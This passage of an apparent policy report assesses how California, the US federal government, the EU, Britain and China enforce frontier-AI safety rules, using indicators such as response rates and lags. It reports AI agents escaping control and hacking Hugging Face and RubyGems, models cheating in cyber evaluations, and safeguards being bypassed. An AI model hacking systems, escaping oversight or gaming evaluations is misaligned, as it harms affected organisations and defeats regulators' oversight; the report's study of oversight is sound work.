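The case also shows how hard it is to calculate a response rate when a developer has many incidents. California's rate is 100% if the lawsuit counts as a response to all 80 or so losses of control, but just over 1% if it counts only as a response to the Hugging Face attack. To choose between these figures, a researcher would need to know what happened in the other cases, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office the details.

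### Does the case rest on SB 53?

The caption of the complaint cites two older laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither the caption nor IBTimes UK's summary of the two claims cites SB 53.

Bonta could still rely on SB 53 within the unfair competition claim without listing it in the caption, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices and lets plaintiffs base a claim on the breach of another statute. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and made misleading statements about safety. SB 53 forbids both where they concern the published framework, so some of his allegations would fit. The own-rule share therefore depends on which laws he invokes within each claim, which the caption doesn't show.

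If SB 53 is among them, the lawsuit tests the Act in its first year, and the own-rule share for this one step is 100%. A court might then have to decide how closely a developer must follow its own framework, which would matter to every company the Act covers. A coder should still note that the state applied the new rule through an older one.

If SB 53 is not among them, the share is zero. The case would still be good evidence that California is willing to confront a frontier developer, but the Act would be untested. Bonta could have had sound reasons for leaving it out. California officials had said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, and a case under general law would survive if Congress or a court struck down state AI laws.

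The older laws also offer different remedies. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, 80 violations would come to $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But a court might count each misleading statement, or each customer who received it, as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger. The court orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

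### What California stood to lose

California has more reason than most governments to protect AI companies. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), these companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, and half of it went to deals linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That money also helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. California put some of these benefits at risk by suing OpenAI, so the lawsuit is stronger evidence of its commitment to AI safety than guidelines would be.

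This is still only one case, and it came when an elected official was unlikely to lose many votes by suing OpenAI. The attack had alarmed the public, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had called for slower development. A case against a popular company over a breach the public had not heard about would be better evidence.

An earlier allegation attracted much less attention. In February, The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. This is the dispute over wording that Gallagher describes. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. When Nolan asked the Attorney General's office about the allegation, a representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

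The state's response to that complaint must therefore be coded as unknown. It may have investigated and found no violation, or it may never have investigated. A failure to investigate would be more worrying than the reporting gap in July, because this complaint concerned the Act's central duty and the state would have had to confront OpenAI without the backing of a public scandal.

### Action by other states

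On 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack. California's subpoena came about 71 days after the disclosure. Alabama has far less investment to lose than California, so its speed is weaker evidence of sacrifice, but its subpoena shows that a state can demand answers from a frontier developer without a frontier AI law.

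The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how 15 states jointly demanded information from the company. A demand counts as a formal step only if the company is legally required to answer, so a researcher would have to check what powers, if any, these states invoked.

At least eight states were also suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to its users, including children, according to the Associated Press. These cases concern a consumer product and provide little evidence of whether states apply rules on catastrophic risk or loss of control, even though a simple count of lawsuits would make American states look very active on frontier AI.

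### Whose evidence California has

SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Before the Act took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Act gave the state no systematic way to verify compliance, which left enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

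The events of 2026 mostly support the advocacy group. The public learned of the attack from the two companies involved. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research conducted the main outside inquiry with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine what a regulator would most want to know, which is how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

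California Attorney General Bonta's subpoena is therefore the closest thing the state has to compelled access. Bonta says OpenAI replied with material that was mostly public already, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Even if OpenAI complied fully, the state would get documents rather than the access to the model that an evaluator would want, and someone in the Attorney General's office would still have to understand what the documents meant.

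The state's best-known figure, 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI, the company it is suing. If OpenAI used a narrow definition, the true number could be much higher, and the state government has no published way to check.

### The federal government's shift to voluntary measures

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it with a law. There is therefore no federal safety rule for frontier developers, and most of the compliance indicators have nothing to measure.

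CAISI, the federal testing centre, has continued testing under its voluntary agreements with the five major US developers. This provides independent evidence, but CAISI's public reports have halted, so outsiders can't tell how often its findings change a decision.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

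The promise of an auditor may have changed little for some signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said earlier that month that they would accept outside monitoring, so if both now appoint auditors, that can't be attributed entirely to the accord. A better test is what the White House does if a signatory appoints nobody, or if an auditor reports something alarming shortly before a major release. Gizmodo reported that in early October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", so researchers at least have an official whose actions they can follow.

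The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has stronger powers. On 30 September, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have been a response to that attack and can't be used to measure how quickly the federal government responded. It does show that a federal agency is willing to investigate the whole industry, which OpenAI says California failed to do.

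The fastest federal action of the year was the imposition of export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June, three days after the model's release. No state acted nearly as quickly, and the controls had nothing to do with an AI safety law. The episode is evidence that Washington does not always favour the industry. It suggests that the administration will restrict a prized domestic product when it sees a threat to national security, although it prefers to decide case by case and keep the evidence private.

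### Pre-emption and the case for restraint

The administration has also tried to limit what the states can do. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in July 2025 after state officials, including Bonta, opposed it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies* mentions his letters objecting to the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, would reduce California's formal commitment without any decision by Californians.

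The administration's main argument is about competition. The December order said that American companies must be free to innovate for the country to win the AI race, and that complying with up to 50 different sets of state rules would be especially hard for start-ups. Trump has presented the race with China as a reason not to slow down, and in September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. A supporter of this view could add that a Chinese lead would itself be a safety problem, because American rules would then have less influence over the most capable systems.

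The argument about conflicting state rules is reasonable, and it would support a single federal safety law. It is a weaker reason to remove state laws before a federal one exists. The argument about China is harder to assess because it depends largely on how much a rule like SB 53 would slow developers down. Requiring them to publish a framework and follow it seems unlikely to decide the race, though requiring a licence before release might have a larger effect.

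A government that openly prefers restraint is not decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, which describes organisations that display rules they don't follow. The federal government has mostly declined to adopt rules, so it scores low on formal commitment and there is little hypocrisy to detect. The accord changes that slightly, because the White House has now put its name to specific promises by the companies.

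### Filling in the indicators

The table gives the values available by late November 2026. "Blank" means that there isn't enough public evidence for a figure.

| Indicator | California | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Blank | No binding safety rule; five major developers have voluntary testing agreements |
| Use of powers | Blank for SB 53 | No powers under a safety rule |
| Response rate | Undefined for the Hugging Face attack, on the officials' reading of SB 53 | Undefined, since no rule sets out qualifying incidents |
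| Lag | About 71 days from OpenAI's disclosure to the subpoena, 118 to the lawsuit | Blank for the July attack; 3 days from release to export controls for Fable 5 |
| Escalation | The investigation led to a subpoena and then to a lawsuit | Blank |
| Own-rule share | Lawsuit: 0 or 1 out of 1, depending on whether it invokes SB 53 | 0, since there is no such rule |
| Resources | Blank | Blank |
| Late deadlines | First annual reports not yet due | Blank |
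| Checked claims | Blank; the count of 80 incidents is OpenAI's own | Blank; CAISI tests models but its reports have halted |
| Influential findings | Blank | At least 1, from Amazon researchers; total unknown |
| Compelled access | Subpoena for documents, with the company's response in dispute | None for testing before release; export controls can restrict a model |

The lag in the table starts on 21 July, when the authorities certainly knew whose models were responsible. It ends at the subpoena because only the month of Bonta's announcement of the investigation is known. The escalation figures are also minimums. Bonta refers to "subpoenas" in the plural, so his office has probably taken more steps than it has announced.

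Some of the information missing from California's record should become available in 2027. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents from 1 January, and the Attorney General must begin annual reports as well. The incident figures will be anonymous and combined, so they could show that developers reported four incidents, for example, but nobody outside the government could match those incidents to the state's responses.

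## What does the record of the European Union show?

Unlike the US federal government, the European Union has a binding safety law for frontier developers, the AI Act, and one regulator in charge of applying it. That regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. By early December it had sent about 30 information requests under the Act and announced no fines.

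### What the Act requires of model providers

The Act's rules for frontier developers apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

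Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risks", must also notify the AI Office that they have such a model, assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents promptly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks of large-scale harm.

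A provider can show that it complies with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Neither company broke the law by not signing the full code, because a provider may comply in some other way, so the missing signatures are weak evidence about the EU's own commitment. They probably make supervision harder, since the AI Office has no agreed text to compare Meta's conduct with.

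The AI Office can demand information, obtain a model and evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Its corrective powers include restricting a model's sale in the EU or recalling it. It would normally start with an information request and move to stronger measures if needed, but it can also fine a company just for obstructing an evaluation. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could pay up to 600 million euros, while California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

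### The first requests

The duties had applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office planned to use the first year to help providers comply, according to EUbusiness. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, recalls the office's approach in that period as very cooperative.

Sources disagree about when the AI Office first used its new powers. Mätzler gives 24 August and quotes the title of the document that providers received, "Simple request for information". A legal summary on Mondaq gives 29 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed on 26 August that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. This rules out 29 August and fits 24 August,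 which was a Monday. The AI Office had therefore waited 22 days before using its powers.

Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The others concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

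Euractiv counted more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies were asked about safety and about twenty about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to about 30, so Euractiv's number is probably the total for both groups. If so, only about a third of the first formal steps under the Act concerned safety, and a researcher who counted them all as safety steps would overstate the AI Office's safety activity about threefold.

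The word "simple" in the title also matters, because a request that a company may ignore isn't a formal step. According to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer simple requests about AI systems, meaning finished applications, but the Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring a request. Euractiv reports that the Commission must repeat the request before it can fine anyone for not answering. On either account, a provider that keeps ignoring requests risks a fine, so these requests count as formal steps.

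### From voluntary documents to possible proceedings

The August requests asked about general practices. The AI Office took longer to make formal demands about particular incidents.

On 31 July Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported their incidents to the Commission before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as reported on 14 October in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) repeated the story in The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but noted that the site had not verified it.

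Virkkunen confirmed part of this in an interview on 9 October, saying that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She may have been referring to the August requests, so her remark doesn't show when the Commission sent the requests about the incidents.

In November a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The French site KultureGeek reports in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* that the Commission sent each company two requests in total and received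 replies on 24 November.

On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A researcher should therefore code the requests and replies as events, and leave the proceedings out until the Commission announces them.

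### A missing incident report

In a separate case, OpenAI may have broken a duty that is easy to check. In May, some of its AI agents got into RubyGems, a platform for sharing software. The platform stopped accepting new users for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

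A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv treats the report as required by the Act, but adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. The duty to report already applied in May, though OpenAI could also argue that nobody had the power to fine it then. OpenAI had still not filed the report 129 days after the platform closed its registrations.

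The spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. That response could be sensible restraint if the AI Office then obtains the report, or decides that none was due and explains why. If it lets the matter drop without a decision, other developers will reasonably conclude that they can judge for themselves which incidents are serious.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

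The known incidents happened while companies were testing their models, and the Act exempts some research. Lawyers disagree about how much this exemption protects the companies.

On the narrow reading, the Act regulates products. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is built around concepts such as "placing on the market", which raises the question of what it can do about an unreleased model. He sees no clear consensus. Four members of the European Parliament go further, saying that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. One of them, Brando Benifei, led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, which gives his view some weight. The four also complained that the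 EU had shelved an AI liability law, and a gap in the Act helps their case for one.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. One basis for this view is Article 55, which covers risks linked to a model's development as well as its sale. On that argument, a company could break the Act by failing to foresee what its model might do in an internal test, even if the test was exempt. Bloomberg's sources describe the possible case against OpenAI and Anthropic in similar terms.

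Commission officials have also described the Act's reach more narrowly. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Another official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

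Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory in California and attacks only a company in Australia. Under the lifecycle reading, the developer may have broken its duty to assess risks. Under the other two readings, the Act doesn't apply because the attack didn't affect the EU market. This probably explains why the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

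*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A broad reading of the Act seems most persuasive for a company that already sells advanced models in Europe and least persuasive for one that has never offered a model there. A court may have to decide the question, and it could rule against the Commission.

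Whichever reading is right, the Commission's choice is some evidence of its commitment, because it could plausibly have cited the research exemption to avoid a confrontation. Instead, it read its law as covering the Hugging Face attack and demanded answers on that basis. Officials in California decided that their own law did not cover the attack.

### Dialogue and the call for penalties

Shortly before the powers took effect, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and civil-society groups, however, argued in a letter to the Commission's leaders that the regime's credibility depended on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

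Three months from 2 August 2026 ended in early November, and six months will end in early February 2027. Proceedings opened in December or January would still fall within the six months, but any fine would almost certainly come later.

So far the AI Office has behaved much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, starting with persuasion and escalating when it fails. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the summary or had ignored informal questions. According to Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests after their voluntary documents proved inadequate. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had received no request in August because the Commission had been in very close contact with them for months.

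This policy makes the count of formal steps harder to interpret. A developer may have received no formal request because it answered every question informally, or because officials were reluctant to press it. Outsiders can't tell which, since the AI Office has not published the content of the informal exchanges or a list of the companies involved.

In November three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed a second open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They asked for the full set of powers to be used, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They have a point, because the AI Office has not yet shown that it will go beyond asking questions. But four months is a short time to build a case that could survive in court, particularly when the law's scope is in dispute.

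### Delay, staffing and American pressure

Other parts of the record suggest less resolve. In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. A spokesperson replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause", according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). But a year later the EU postponed part of the Act.

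The European Union delayed part of its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus moved the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now due in December 2027 were originally set for August 2026, so they will start 16 months late. When the European Commission proposed the changes, it said that consultations during 2025 had revealed problems with implementation.

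The EU kept the original dates for its rules on general-purpose models. This is good evidence that it did not abandon those rules under pressure from industry, but keeping the dates may have been the easier choice. The high-risk rules would have burdened companies throughout Europe, whereas most of the companies that build the most advanced models are American or Chinese, so Europeans bear less of the direct expense of regulating them. The main exception is Mistral, which Kraus connects with France's turn against binding rules for such models. A formal step against Mistral over safety would therefore be much stronger evidence of commitment than one against OpenAI. Mistral, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request in August.

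Acting against American companies also risks retaliation from the US government. After the EU announced an 890-million-euro fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. The fine shows that the EU will confront a large American company when it has a law it is used to applying. But the fine could also make officials more cautious about the AI Act, since every new case makes retaliation more likely. If the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic slip past January without explanation, researchers should check whether trade talks were under way at the time.

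The AI Office had about 125 staff in October, according to The New Indian Express. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Office had announced at the end of July 38 more posts for monitoring AI companies. Benifei considers the total nowhere near enough. It comes to about 12 people for each of the ten or so developers that received safety requests, but the Office also promotes the use of AI, handles copyright and oversees many applications. If only the 38 work on these developers, there are about four for each, and it is not known how many of them could test a model.

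Member states enforce much of the rest of the Act. When enforcement began, the Commission said that successful enforcement would depend on governments properly designating and funding their national authorities, which suggests that some had not yet done so. Governments that designate their authorities late should score lower, but the delay has little effect on the model rules, which the AI Office enforces itself.

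### Whose evidence the AI Office has

When the AI Office requests information, it gets the developer's own account, and the developer can be fined for lying. To check that account, the AI Office needs access to the models, which in May 2026 depended on the companies' goodwill. According to CNA's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*, OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while access had not yet come up in four or five meetings with Anthropic. After the US imposed export controls in June, it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

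The AI Office has had a legal right to evaluate models since August. It also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser. But if the US government forbids an American company to hand over a model, the company can't obey both the US and the EU, and the EU's practical remedy would be to keep the model off its market.

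The second open letter asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves. Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent developers guidance on external evaluation with its requests, and that advanced models are becoming harder to assess. Such guidance could improve the evidence if it stops developers from choosing lenient evaluators, but it does not give officials evidence of their own.

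The AI Office has also opened a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on others' models. These could reveal violations that developers leave out of their replies, but there are no published figures yet on how many reports have arrived or what happened to them.

### Filling in the indicators

These values describe the EU's public record up to 4 December 2026.

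| Indicator | European Union |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Blank; about ten developers of the most advanced models received safety requests |
| Use of powers | 1 of 4: information requests, but no announced use of compulsory evaluation, corrective orders or fines |
| Response rate | At least 2 of 5 developers with reported incidents, on the broad reading of the Act; undefined on the narrow one |
| Lag | 72 to 85 days from OpenAI's disclosure to the request about the incidents; 63 to 76 days for Anthropic |
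| Escalation | None announced |
| Own-rule share | 100% of the AI Office's known steps; lower for the EU as a whole |
| Resources | Between about 4 and 12 staff per developer, depending on who counts |
| Late deadlines | None for the model rules; 16 months for the first group of high-risk duties |
| Checked claims | Blank |
| Influential findings | Blank |
| Compelled access | A legal right since 2 August 2026, with no announced use |

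The response rate counts developers because nobody outside the companies and the Commission knows how many incidents there were. The five developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. The true figure could be higher than two, since Virkkunen did not name the Chinese companies that received requests or say what the AI Office had asked them. It would also change if some of the incidents had no effect in the EU.

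The lags are ranges because Bloomberg dates the requests about the incidents only to October, and Euronews had reported them by 14 October. The lags start on the days the companies publicly disclosed the incidents, 21 July for OpenAI and 30 July for Anthropic, although both had told the Commission earlier. Measured from 2 August, when the AI Office could first have acted, the lag is 60 to 73 days. California took about 71 days to subpoena OpenAI, so the two regulators took about as long to send formal questions. California then sued 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. If the Commission opens proceedings at the end of January, it will have been 194 days since that disclosure.

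If the AI Office opened those proceedings, its escalation rate would be about 7% counting all 30 or so requests, or 100% counting only the two developers known to have faced questions about their incidents. The second figure would be more useful, because most of the other requests concerned copyright. The own-rule share also needs careful interpretation. Competition and data protection cases against Google, Meta and OpenAI lower it for the EU as a whole, even though they show that European authorities had confronted these companies before the AI Act gave them another way to do so.

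## What do the records of Britain, China and South Korea show?

Britain tests frontier models before release, although no law requires developers to hand them over. China and South Korea both have binding AI rules, but China uses its rules mainly to control content, and South Korea has postponed the fines under its new Act.

### Britain tests models by agreement

Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding provisions on general-purpose AI in British law, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None places a duty on model providers. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover. Most of the compliance indicators therefore have nothing to measure in Britain.

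Regulators can still act under older laws. In January 2026 Ofcom, the media regulator, used the Online Safety Act to open an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that users had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI. The case shows that a British regulator will confront a company closely tied to a frontier developer, but it is little evidence of how Britain would handle a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

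Britain's main contribution is its AI Security Institute. The government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, and the institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. That is almost twice its current annual budget, but the yearly increase depends on how long the money is meant to last. There is no reliable current figure for staff, but in 2025 the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, which would be a large team for the handful of developers it works with.

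The new money was part of a larger package. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, counts at least £415 million for AI security. Less than a third of that goes to the institute, and the rest goes to biosecurity and cyber defence. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the package as a way to scale up British AI companies as well as to keep the country safe. Spending this much is real evidence of commitment, since the government could have used the money elsewhere, but it doesn't require developers to do anything.

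OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shared models with the institute, but Hersey reported that civil-society groups were concerned that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its commitments because of the new way it released models. If a company calls a public release experimental, for example, people may disagree about when its promise to test before release applies.

By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, and its testers could get around the safeguards of every one, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The institute had no power to hold back any of them. Schwab and colleagues note that companies choose which models to submit, so the number tested doesn't show how many important models the institute never saw.

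The AI Security Institute does publish awkward findings. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to Schwab and colleagues, it also disclosed that month nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A state laboratory can therefore cause the same kind of incident as a developer. The October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). It would be a good sign if the unit could also investigate the institute.

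### When a developer declines

A developer faces no legal consequences if it declines to share a model with Britain. Outright refusals are also hard to find, because a company that never offers a model leaves no public record of refusing. The closest thing to a test was the White House request that reportedly led to the institute losing early access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models in September 2026.

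The institute can still test a model after release, as any customer could. If a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators can run the model without the developer's help. The institute and CAISI, for instance, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. But a test after release comes too late to prevent harm from a dangerous model whose weights anyone can already download.

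In November the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps Britain would need to fill in order to do more. They include the lack of statutory powers for model access, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. Legislation could fill all three, though the American government could still forbid American companies to cooperate.

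Britain also depends on the companies for resources, not just access. According to techUK, Britain's new biosecurity initiative will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more than the government's latest addition to the institute's budget. There is no evidence that this has softened any test result, but it gives ministers a reason to avoid a public dispute with either company. Researchers should therefore watch how the institute reports its next serious finding about them.

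### Has a British finding changed an official decision?

In a letter dated 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also said, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

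The next day Burnham cited the institute's conclusion before a committee of MPs. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The institute's conclusion probably counts as one influential finding. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, but he had also been talking to the institute, so its advice may have reached him earlier.

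A cyberattack had also forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it took both the attack and the letter to change his mind. Outside researchers can't tell how much each influenced him.

None of Burnham's announcements placed a condition on a developer. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The one bill he promised to pass, on cybersecurity, requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but it covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. A hospital might therefore have to report an attack by an AI agent when the company that built the agent did not.

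The institute may have more influence on companies than on ministers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's work with developers has helped fix vulnerabilities before models are widely used. If so, Britain has made some models safer without issuing orders. But this is the government's account of its own institute, and the fixes happen in private, so outsiders can't count them.

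In principle, a government's commitment can be substantive without a law, because it can bear costs and press companies without one. Britain has paid for independent evidence and publishes some of it. But it has not yet shown what it would do if a company refused to cooperate, and ministers could end the arrangement without repealing anything. The government could show how it would respond without passing a new law, for example by refusing to buy AI services from a developer that withholds a model from the institute. Doing so to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be especially strong evidence of commitment.

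### China enforces its rules on content

A provider of generative AI in China may need official approval before offering a service to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total has almost certainly grown. Because a company with three chatbots can appear three times in this total, we can't use it to work out what share of frontier developers have filed.

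The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns, including one against the misuse of AI that began in April 2025. By June it said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. The targets included unregistered services, software for making fake nude images, and the use of AI to spread rumours or impersonate people. This is far more activity, by volume, than any Western regulator of AI can show.

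These totals are not fines, however, and they don't identify the developers involved. For penalties, the Interim Measures mostly refer regulators to older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. A fine for a chatbot's answers may therefore appear in the statistics for another law, which makes the own-rule share hard to calculate even with a complete list of cases.

The state checks filings against technical requirements from February 2024, which list 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", a category that includes subversion and threats to national security as well as violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongdoing, and seven concern the rights of other people, such as privacy. The last two concern accuracy and reliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. A provider must test its model on a bank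 of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse.

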